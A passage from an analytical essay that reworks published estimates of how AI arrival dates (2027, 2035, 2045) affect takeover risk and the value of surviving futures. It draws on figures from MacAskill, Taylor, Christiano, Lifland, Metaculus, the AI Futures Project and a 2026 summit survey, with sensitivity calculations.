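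| No other catastrophe | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Good-enough values empowered | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| No reflective or aggregation failure | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.38 | 1.04 |
| All four rows multiplied | 1.31 | 1.56 | 1.75 | 1.62 |
| Share of the lead from the last two rows (log scale) | 85% | 86% | 87% | 81% |

In every comparison, more than four fifths of the lead comes from the last two rows, for which neither author shows any working. If both had kept their 2027 figures in these rows for 2035, the later date would lead by only 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill.

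This makes it harder to verify Forethought's statement that extreme concentration of power is the main reason the future looks worse if AI arrives early. The row for extreme concentration accounts for 19% of the lead over 2027 on Taylor's figures and 17% on MacAskill's. However, less extreme concentration also influenced both of their guesses about values. If it explains the whole difference in the values row, concentration of power would be the main reason for both, accounting for 68% of the lead on Taylor's figures and about 62% on MacAskill's.

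Concentration of power could contribute less than this and still contribute more than the last row, which accounts for 36% of Taylor's lead and 42% of MacAskill's. To do so, it would have to explain about a third of the difference in Taylor's guesses about values and somewhat over half of the difference in MacAskill's.

Concentration could also affect the last row. Forethought argues that when a handful of people control most resources, groups with different values have fewer chances to trade and different moral views no longer compete. Control by 100 people might harm reflection and aggregation in some of the same ways. The statement about concentration could therefore be right, but readers can't confirm it from the published numbers because neither author says how much each reason contributed.

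Forethought also says the growing influence of authoritarian governments is the main reason the future looks worse if AI arrives late. MacAskill's figures fit this explanation fairly well. A lower chance of good-enough values accounts for 73% of the drop from his 2035 estimate to his 2045 estimate, and he thinks people with such values are much less likely to hold power if China dominates.

For Taylor, 57% of 2035's lead over 2045 comes from the last row, where her estimate falls from 55% to 40%. Her hopes for liberal democracy in the 2035 scenario partly explain this, but her worry about meme wars and her selection argument don't depend on which country leads. MacAskill's estimates in that row are almost the same, at 41.6% for 2035 and 40.1% for 2045. So both put 2035 well ahead of 2045, but largely because of different rows.

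### How much error would change the order

Small changes to Taylor's guesses are enough to remove the lead of 2035 over 2027. If she lowered her 2035 figures from 65% to 55% for good-enough values and from 55% to 50% for the last row, the total would be

0.80 × 0.96 × 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.211

Her total for 2027 is 0.210. If she changed only one row, she would have to lower her figure for values by about 15 points or her figure for the last row by about 13. MacAskill's lead would disappear if he lowered his figure for values by 7 points, from 19.5% to 12.5%, a cut of more than a third.

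All of these changes reduce 2035's lead. Taylor's guesses could just as well be too low for 2035 or too high for 2027, which would make the true lead larger. A simple error model estimates how often the ranking would stay the same if her guesses could be wrong in either direction.

With no observed frequency to compare against, an error here means the difference between Taylor's published guess and the one she would settle on after much more thought. The calculation also needs these assumptions:

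- Her first two rows contain no error, and the fifth factor, which she set to 1, is equal for both dates.
- Each guess in the last two rows has an error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two thirds of the errors are smaller than that.
- The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and nothing apart from her estimates favours either date.
- The four errors are independent, so a guess that is too high for 2027 tells us nothing about the guess for 2035.

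The calculation is first-order, meaning that it treats the errors as small and converts each one into a proportional change. Ten points is 0.10/0.65, or about 15%, of her 2035 figure for values, and 20% of her 2027 figure for the last row. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the ratio between the two totals is then

√[(0.10/0.65)² + (0.10/0.55)² + (0.10/0.57)² + (0.10/0.50)²] = 0.357

The estimated ratio is 1.31. Its logarithm is 0.268, which is 0.75 standard deviations above zero, the value at which the two dates would be equally good. On a bell curve, that corresponds to a probability of about 77% that 2035 is better than 2027. This result is approximate because an error of 20% is not very small.

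The 77% probability that the ranking is right also depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 10 points, which nobody has measured. It would be 93% with a standard deviation of 5 points and 69% with 15. The 77% fits Taylor and MacAskill's own doubts about the ranking, since it leaves a 23% chance that the order is wrong.

The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic, because some errors would affect both dates. Suppose Taylor is too optimistic about human values in general and should lower her figures for both dates by a fifth. Her figure for 2035 would fall from 65% to 52% and her figure for 2027 from 57% to 45.6%, but the 2035 figure would still be 1.14 times the 2027 figure. Any error that changes both figures by the same proportion leaves their ratio unchanged. If the errors in each row have a correlation of 0.5 between the two dates, so that a guess that is too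 high for one is often too high for the other, the probability that 2035 is better rises to about 85%.

Mistakes about how the date affects the outcome don't cancel. For example, Taylor might be wrong about how much more likely hasty lock-in of values is if AI arrives in 2027, which would affect her 2027 estimate but not her 2035 estimate.

MacAskill's figures need a different test, because an error of 10 points would be more than half of his 16.0% for values in 2027. If each of his last two rows has an independent error of 18% of its value, similar to Taylor's, the probability that 2035 is better than 2027 is about 89%. With errors of 30%, the probability falls to 77%. The larger errors may be more realistic for him because he has little confidence in the last row.

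These tests keep the structure of the model fixed. One assumption that affects the result is that a future that avoids takeover but isn't near-best has no value. Suppose instead that every such future is worth 0.1. The value of the future given no takeover is then the probability of a near-best future plus 0.1 times the probability of anything else. For MacAskill this gives

2035: 0.068 + 0.1 × 0.932 = 0.161

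2027: 0.044 + 0.1 × 0.956 = 0.139

MacAskill's ratio between the two dates falls from 1.56 to 1.16. Taylor's falls less, from 1.31 to 1.20, because near-best futures make up more of her total. Both sets of estimates still favour 2035, but MacAskill's now do so less strongly than Taylor's. On his figures, a researcher would then do more good by preparing for 2027 if she could lower takeover risk there by 16% more than in 2035, rather than 56% more.

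## Estimates of how good a surviving future would be

In *Better Futures*, published five months before the 2026 table, MacAskill (2025) argues that humanity could avoid catastrophe and still miss most of the future's potential value. He puts the chance that we survive this century above 80%, and the value of the future if we do at less than 10% of the best feasible future's value. He describes both figures as close to his own views. He wrote two of the essays in the series with Fin Moorhouse, a colleague at Forethought, and a supplement with the economist Philip Trammell.

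### The room for improvement

With survival (S) at 80% and flourishing (F) at 10%, the S × F model gives the future an expected value of 0.08. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 1 × 0.10 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add 0.02, the same gain as removing every risk to survival.

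For any S and F, the ratio between the two gains is

S(1 − F) / [(1 − S)F] = [S / (1 − S)] × [(1 − F) / F]

With MacAskill's figures, this ratio is 4 × 9 = 36. It rises to 19 × 19 = 361 with S at 95% and F at 5%, and falls to 1.9 with S at 65% and F at 50%. The ratio is above 1 whenever F is lower than S, so MacAskill could be far wrong about both numbers and still be right that flourishing has more room to improve, though how much more depends heavily on the numbers.

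A problem with more room for improvement isn't necessarily a better one to work on. MacAskill and Trammell guess that poor surviving futures are about 100 times as large a problem as failing to survive, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times as hard to make progress on. They expect poor futures to remain more neglected because people already want to stay alive. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. By that measure, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% risk of a disaster that killed them all, but there is no similar demand for deciding who should own other star systems.

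MacAskill and Trammell say the neglect and difficulty of work on flourishing roughly cancel out. Taken literally, that would make this work about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. They conclude only that its value is at least "in the same ballpark", and MacAskill says his main doubt is whether anyone can make progress on it.

### A narrow target

F is low if few of the futures we might get come close to the best. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that very few do. It measures a future's value by comparing it with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. A future is worth 0.3 if it is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. The paper defines the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future is worth at least 0.9 and a mostly-great one at least 0.5.

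These definitions make their claim demanding. In a "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people are all free and wonderfully happy, there is no war, the natural world is restored and animals suffer very little. If this utopia is worth less than 0.5, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than getting the utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive.

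Part of their case is that a single mistake could remove most of such a world's value. People might treat billions of digital minds as mere software, or give them all votes and lose something important in human values. They might fill space with beings in constant bliss when knowledge and friendship also matter, or with rich, striving lives when only bliss matters. The people in these worlds might never notice the mistake.

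A simple model in the essay illustrates this by treating the value of the future as the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The best feasible future, taken as the 99.99th percentile of the product, has a value of about 0.64, so the average future is worth about 5% as much. The same calculation gives 8% with four factors, 14% with three and 25% with two. The model supports a figure below 10% only if there are at least four factors, and nobody knows how many there are.

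Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask which moral views would be easy to satisfy. On some views, twice the resources, equally well used, produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a civilisation that filled every galaxy would have to use most of its resources for almost exactly the best thing to achieve most of that value. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views "fussy".

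A view that limits how much good humanity can do may still be hard to satisfy if it counts good and bad separately, with a limit on each. Suppose one star system of happy lives gets more than halfway to the limit for good. If the two limits are symmetrical, one star system of misery gets more than halfway to the limit for bad. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars would then fail to be mostly great if just one star's worth of it were bad.

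The easygoing views subtract the bad from the good and then apply a low upper limit to the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these views implausible because they imply that a tiny change in the balance between good and bad, spread over millions of galaxies, could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-best one.

### Whether people would aim for it

People can hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers design them. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask in the next essay in the series, *Convergence and Compromise*, whether people with power would work out what makes a future good and then try to create one.

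They doubt that most would, whether or not there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are such facts, the truth may strike people as alien, and they may ignore it or avoid learning it. If there aren't, there is little reason to expect different people to reach the same conclusions on reflection. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences was best.

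Advanced AI could help people reason, but people might choose AI advisers that broadly share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers today. Greater wealth might leave people with more to spend on others after meeting their own needs, but billionaires currently give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn in a year, by the essay's rough estimate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants to fill the universe with as much wellbeing as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works less well between groups that each want every galaxy for a different purpose, and it fails if so few people hold power that none of them has the right values.

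Threats could also spoil these bargains. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst threats, the future would lose only about two percentage points of value on a view that weighs good and bad equally, but it would be worse than extinction on a view that counts bad things 100 times as much as good ones.

In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the value of a surviving future at less than 1% of what it might be. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments in the essay, then lowered it to 5–10% after analysing them in more depth. The essay doesn't show how he derived either figure from the arguments. In the 2026 table, his total for 2035 (6.8%) is within that range, while his totals for 2027 (4.4%) and 2045 (4.3%) are just below it.

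### Objections to the estimates

One objection is that value may be less concentrated in near-best futures than Taylor and MacAskill assumed for the table. In the five-factor model, which supports this objection, near-best futures are so rare that they supply only about 0.5% of the expected value, and all mostly-great futures together supply about 8%. The rest comes from futures worth less than half as much as the best.

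Counting only near-best futures is therefore justified only if the target is narrow and there is a reasonable chance that people aim for it and hit it. If they did so in 5% of surviving worlds and the other 95% followed the model, near-best futures would supply about half of the expected value, and the other half would still be too much to ignore.

In *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Tremlett (2026) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, to put objections to Moorhouse, who answered in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. One reader accepted that the target was narrow but asked why anyone should aim for it if they would probably miss. He preferred steady improvement towards a very good future that was easier to reach.

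Moorhouse replied that making great futures more likely is a rule of thumb for raising expected value, and that nobody should follow it regardless of the consequences. He also hoped that both approaches would recommend similar actions, since concentration of power looks bad under both. The reader answered that the approaches can conflict, because the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the best outcome.

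Moorhouse also warned that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a bleak world, because the score measures how a future compares with the best feasible one. A future worth 0.00001 of the best feasible could contain far more joy and freedom than humanity has known so far.

MacAskill says that readers who don't believe in correct values can interpret F by replacing "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. F then still has a meaning, but it differs from person to person. Two people who agreed about everything that would happen could give 0.30 and 0.01 without either being mistaken. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument also implies that most people should expect a lower F on this reading, because others are unlikely to end up with the same preferences.

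It may also be impossible to predict what early work on the far future will do. MacAskill and Trammell say their case is most likely to fail for this kind of reason. For example, rules for distant space may matter only after AI has transformed the world, and by then early work could be irrelevant or have done harm. They reply that such work can be worthwhile even after they cut its estimated value by 90%, and that AI safety looked just as hopeless before researchers built a field around it. However, the growth of a field is only weak evidence that its work improves the future. MacAskill and Trammell add that work on the more neglected problems looks better if AGI is at least three years away, because it needs time to have an effect.

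The essays also mostly leave out futures worse than extinction. Moorhouse told readers that he and MacAskill did this to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider such futures very unlikely. But the supplement assumes F is positive. If it were negative, raising the chance of survival would lower the expected value of the future.

### Christiano's overlapping probabilities

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then ran the Alignment Research Center, took a different approach in a 2023 post called *My views on "doom"*. People often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and he answered several versions of the question separately:

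- He gave AI takeover a probability of 22%. This was 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for later systems that AI builds.
- He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, with 11% from takeover and 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars. By powerful AI he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete.
- He gave 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years.

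The outcomes overlap, so adding the three headline figures would count some futures two or three times. We can separate the outcomes using his smaller estimates.

| What happens | Probability | Takeover | Most people die within ten years | Future irreversibly damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and most people live | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
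| Most people die without a takeover | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity damages its future in another way | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |
| Total | 100% | 22% | 20% | 46% |

The 15% in the fourth row covers outcomes such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy.

A journalist could quote 15%, 20%, 22% or 46% as Christiano's "p(doom)", all from the same set of beliefs. Reading 46% as the chance that AI kills everyone would more than double his 20% figure for most people dying, which itself includes deaths that no AI system intended. Quoting only the 22% for takeover would leave out more than half of the 46% chance he gave to the future being ruined.

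Christiano warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. He said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. The difference between his 20% and 22% therefore means little, but his 46% is an estimate for a different question.

He doesn't appear to have published a revised list since 2023, but he clarified some of the figures in replies to readers. By "most humans" he meant more than half. He also put the chance of takeover by AI that humans build at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, while his 15% estimate assumes realistic efforts.

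Christiano's estimates also give different chances of survival depending on how it is defined. Taylor and MacAskill's first factor covers only takeover, so on his estimates it would be 78%. The chance is 69% if survival also requires that most people don't die, and 54% if it requires avoiding all irreversible damage. A world that avoids irreversible damage for ten years can still turn out far worse than it might have been, so none of these figures is the probability of a near-best future.

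### Where to set the bar

The threshold for calling a future good can affect an estimate more than any disagreement about events. In the five-factor model, about 14% of futures are worth at least a tenth as much as the best feasible one, about 0.6% at least half as much, and about 0.03% at least nine tenths as much. Three people who fully accept this model could therefore give these three different probabilities that the future will be good.

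The moral view used to score outcomes matters just as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a view with no upper limit on value and 0.8 on a view with a limit. They also compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 10% chance of dystopia and a 20% chance of extinction.

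If a near-best future scores 1 and a dystopia scores −1 on both moral views, the ambitious plan is worth 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 on either view. The cautious plan is worth about 0.05 on the unlimited view and 0.77 on the limited one. Which plan is better depends on the moral view, even though the probabilities of the outcomes are the same on both.

What counts as survival depends on how futures are scored. The supplement counts a future locked into less than 0.001 of the best feasible value as a failure to survive. On the unlimited view, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001, so a world permanently settled at that level would count as an existential catastrophe even though everyone in it was happy. MacAskill supports his 80% estimate for survival with surveys and forecasts about disasters such as extinction, which don't measure how likely humanity is to exceed such a threshold.

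The same problem may explain much of the gap between Taylor's 65% and MacAskill's 19.5% for good-enough values in the 2035 scenario. Suppose both expect the people in charge to be broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism with probability 15%, decent but not utilitarian with probability 50%, and selfish or malevolent with probability 35%. If Taylor counts the first two groups as good enough, she gets 65%. If MacAskill thinks there is a 90% chance that only the first group qualifies, he gets

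0.90 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.65 = 0.20

These inputs are invented, but they nearly reproduce both published figures while assuming no disagreement about who will hold power. Neither author has published a breakdown like this, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from different predictions and how much from different standards for a good future.

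## Estimates of risk and leverage by arrival date

Few people have published estimates of how the chance of an AI takeover depends on when AI arrives, and Taylor and MacAskill didn't estimate it for arrival in 2027, 2035 or 2045. In *Forecasting thread* (September 2022), the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote that he knew of many surveys on the chance of existential catastrophe from AI, or on when advanced AI would arrive, but none on how the chance of catastrophe depends on the arrival date. He asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and the related site LessWrong for their numbers and posted his own.

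### Lifland's forecast

Lifland first put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 50%, then divided the other 50% among three ways of succeeding. He gave 10% to worlds in which alignment, the task of making AI pursue what people intend, needs only common-sense effort. He gave 20% to worlds in which researchers solve it through hard technical work, probably with weaker AI systems helping to align stronger ones. The last 20% went to worlds in which the technical work is just as hard, but companies and governments also coordinate to slow down.

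He thought the arrival date hardly matters if alignment is easy. It probably matters most for the hard technical work, because a later date gives the field longer to grow. He wasn't sure whether a later date helps coordination. It probably brings more warning shots, meaning accidents that alert people to the danger, but the companies in the lead by then might not care about alignment.

He used these intuitions to derive, "very roughly", a risk for each arrival window. The table multiplies each risk by his probability that AGI arrives in that window. The last two columns use shorter timelines, invented here for illustration.

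| AGI arrives | Risk of catastrophe | Lifland's 2022 weight | Adds to total (points) | Illustrative shorter weight | Adds to total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65 | 0% | 0 |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.80 | 45% | 27.00 |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.40 | 35% | 19.25 |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.50 | 12% | 6.00 |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.10 | 8% | 3.60 |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45 | 100% | 55.85 |

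Lifland noted that 50.45% was consistent with his original guess of about 50%. If the sum had come to 70%, he would have had to change the risks, the weights or the original guess. But he already had 50% in mind when he chose the five risks, so the agreement is not independent evidence for that figure.

The check also can't test how risk depends on arrival date, which was the question he had asked. With his weights, risks that fall with later arrival (90%, 80%, 60%, 50% and 36%) give a total of 50.3%, and risks that rise (30%, 35%, 45%, 50% and 58%) give 50.2%, so both sets would have passed.

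The illustrative weights raise the probability of AGI before 2040 from 37% to 80%, but the total risk rises by only 5.4 points. Using Lifland's risk estimates, someone certain that AGI will arrive between 2025 and 2030 would put the total risk at 60%, and someone certain that it will arrive after 2060 would put it at 45%. People who accept his estimates can therefore disagree about the date by several decades and differ by at most 15 points on the total risk.

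Lifland didn't define AGI in his forecast. A weaker definition puts more weight on earlier arrival dates, but it should also lower the risk attached to those dates. He told one reader that he wasn't confident the first misaligned AGI could cause an existential catastrophe, especially under weaker definitions.

### Steeper estimates

Others who entered numbers in the thread thought the date mattered more. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI timelines with Lifland, and Ryan Greenblatt, whose arguments for focusing on early dates appeared above. Kokotajlo announced in October 2022 that the thread had also become a question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2022), *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* The Metaculus figures below are from October and November 2025. The two totals use the same weights as the previous table.

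| AGI arrives | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Greenblatt | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 95% | 73% | 50% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 90% | 53% | 50% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 75% | 41% | 28% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 16% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 50% | 28% | 15% |
| Total with Lifland's 2022 weights | 50.5% | 60.7% | 34.6% | 22.0% |
| Total with the illustrative weights | 55.9% | 76.8% | 44.0% | 35.4% |

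The shorter timelines add about 16 points to Kokotajlo's total and 13 to the Metaculus total, but only 5 to Lifland's. One participant in the thread thought later arrival was more dangerous, giving 18% for 2025–2030 and 45% for after 2060. The same change in weights lowers that person's total from about 32% to 21%. News that AI is coming sooner should therefore change people's overall estimates by different amounts, and sometimes in different directions.

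These differences also matter to people who want to improve the future that follows if humanity avoids catastrophe, since their work has value only in that case. Suppose the work adds 0.01 to the value of that future whenever AI arrives, and that avoiding existential catastrophe is the same as avoiding takeover. On Lifland's figures, the work's expected value is 0.0040 if AI arrives in 2027 and 0.0050 if it arrives in 2045, a gain of 25%. On the Metaculus figures, it rises from 0.0050 to 0.0084, a gain of 68%. The case for Forethought's tentative advice that these people focus on 2045 is much stronger if the Metaculus forecasters are right.

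There are reasons to doubt these forecasts. The question is due to resolve in January 2125, so most of the forecasters will never learn their scores. The first window has already closed without AGI, so nobody can ever score the 50% that forecasters gave for it. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a commenter who says some people have joked about betting low on such questions because nobody will collect the points if humanity is gone. He also thought one of his own comments had arguably moved the Metaculus estimates by about 10%.

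The post also reports that Metaculus forecasters contradicted one another. At the time, their forecasts of existential catastrophe by arrival date ran from 50% down to 9.3%, while a more popular question put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 0.3%. Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, which explains some of the gap, but the post still describes the two forecasts as definitely inconsistent.

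A similar gap remained in October 2025. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 2% on *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). On the question about arrival dates, the forecast risk for AGI in the 2030s was fourteen times as high. Both forecasts could be right if most catastrophes leave some people alive five years after AGI. Different people may also have answered the two questions.

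### How the expected dates have moved

Lifland's 2022 weights imply a median date for AGI of about 2050, assuming that every year from 2040 to 2060 is equally likely. He and Kokotajlo now work at the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group now forecasts several milestones. One is AGI, by which it means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It defines two of the others by what an AI company would choose to do:

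- **Automated coder.** The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI researcher.** The company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
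| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, with no deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change between January and April mainly to faster progress in AI coding. The forecasters rely heavily on measurements of how long a software task AI can complete, made by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Kokotajlo had thought the length of task AI can complete doubled every 5.5 months, and he revised that to 4 months.

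In August the group added a method that people can follow with a calculator. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters estimate how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI, subtract 1 to get the gain over working without it, and assume that this gain grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that engineers currently work 2 times as fast, that the gain doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed of 20 times. The time remaining is then

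5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] = 5 × 4.25 = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives about May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives 15 months, or about November 2027. The forecasters suspected that the staff overestimated their own speed, but this would distort the doubling time only if the overestimate had been growing.

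Inputs like these don't explain all of the disagreement between the two men. In an earlier explanation, the AI Futures Project attributed much of the disagreement outside the model to a "pure vibes-level difference". It felt natural to Kokotajlo that progress in coding agents would produce an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer.

By November the group's forecasts had largely converged, and all of its members thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts had been the earliest in the group, had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this very unexpected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

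The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* that timelines should shorten, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought that people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier. Ramez Naam disputed the evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He cited data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than METR's benchmark results suggest, and that the gap is widening.

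If Lifland still held his 2022 risk estimates, moving his median date for AGI from 2050 to 2027 would raise his total risk by at most about ten percentage points. But the new dates can't directly replace his old weights. Those weights must be the probabilities of each date after accounting for people's decisions to slow down, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecasts since August assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

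The reason AI arrives late may matter more than the date. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast in July 2026, Kokotajlo discussed "Plan A", his group's proposal for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he put the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%, and his group gave the plan or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. In 2022 he had put the risk at 75% if AGI arrived in the 2030s and 50% if it arrived later.

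The figures aren't strictly comparable. Under Plan A, AI as good as top human experts arrives in the mid-2030s, and only superintelligence is delayed until 2040. Kokotajlo may also have changed his mind in other ways. But much of the drop makes sense even if he hadn't, because governments in Plan A use the extra years to solve alignment, open up AI research and spread power more widely. In an ordinary late-arrival scenario, the delay might only mean that AI was harder to build.

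### A survey of people who work on the problem

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the study of existential risk, surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more, which pulled the mean above the median.

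The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave 2033 as the year by which AGI was 50% likely. Some said they would have given an earlier year if the definition had left out physical work.

People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25² = 0.0625). With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

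Even from a strong correlation, we couldn't infer how any of these people thought risk depends on the date. Suppose one respondent expects AGI in 2029 and thinks the risk is 50% whenever it comes. Another expects it in 2039 and thinks the risk is 15% whenever it comes. The respondent with the later date gives the lower risk, but neither believes that AGI would be safer if it came later. The pattern could come from a difference in outlook, since someone who thinks AI is easy to improve may expect it both to arrive early and to be hard to control.

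A rough calculation suggests that estimates like Lifland's could explain little of the correlation. His risk estimate falls from 60% to 55% between the middle of the 2025–2030 window and the middle of the next, or by about 0.7 points a year. Half of the summit's dates lay between 2031 and 2036, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.7 years if the dates were normally distributed. If everyone shared Lifland's slope, differences in expected dates would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in the risk estimates, compared with the actual 24. The correlation would then be only about −0.1, unless people's dates were also related to their general pessimism. To learn what respondents thought about early and late arrival, the organisers would have had to ask each of them to estimate the risk for several arrival dates, as Lifland did.

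A critic objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they shared a particular set of views, and had given them memos by prominent people with those views. He said the organisers then presented the answers as what leaders in the field think, while he guessed that this group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He mainly objected to the survey's clearest result on priorities, that 43 of the 59 wanted more resources to go to preventing humans from using AI to seize power.

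The organisers accepted that an event on existential risk attracts people who worry about it. But they said they soon began ranking the memos by attendees' votes, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. They thought the influence was real but smaller than the critic suggested. They answered the criticism of the memos better than the criticism of the invitations. Another reader listed five schools of thought that the critic's description left out, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee thought that about half of these had been decently represented.

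Selection can distort the correlation as well as the averages. People are more likely to work on the problem if they expect AGI soon or think it very dangerous, so those who expect late, safe AI mostly stay away. Their absence would make the link between early dates and high risk look weaker at the summit than it is among researchers in general.

### Weighting dates by leverage

*Timelines to what? A proposal*, the blog post that gives early efforts three times as much weight, applies that weight to "decision importance" rather than to the probability that AI arrives by a certain date. Decision importance is the share of the most important decisions about AI that people will make in each period. The two differ because some of these decisions come after the technology arrives, such as how to use it once humanity has survived its arrival. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI research will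 be fully automated by September 2028 but puts only 15% of decision importance before 2029.

The author multiplies each share by his estimate of leverage and scales the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45.0 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25.0 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20.0 | 19% |
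| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

This moves the period before 2029 from the smallest share to the largest, and the period after 2036 from the largest to the smallest. The author took both multipliers from the 2024 survey mentioned earlier and thinks the true ratios could as easily be higher as lower. With milder multipliers of 1.5 and 2/3, the four weights would be about 24%, 27%, 21% and 28%, which hardly favours any period.

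A single decision can be much less sensitive to the multipliers than the weights are. The post's example is a person who could take a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028, which would make her 40% more effective in each later year through 2036. Before any adjustment for leverage, she would lose at most the 15% of decision importance that falls before 2029 and gain 0.4 × (25% + 20%) = 18%, so she should take the degree. If early work counts three times as much, the loss rises to 45 and the gain stays at 18, so she should start work now.

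The answer changes at a multiplier of 18/15 = 1.2, so the author's figure of 3 could be far too high without affecting his advice. Adjusting for the quality of the future, using Taylor and MacAskill's estimates, lowers the 3 only to about 1.9 to 2.3, which is still above 1.2.

### Broad timelines and short ones

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them have wide ranges themselves. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is already doubling the pace of science and technology. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

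He thinks that governments should do more to prepare for early arrival, but that people already working on AI risk may be doing too little work that takes five years or more to pay off. His example is writing a book, which might take about five years to have an effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive first, which reduces the book's value by only 20%.

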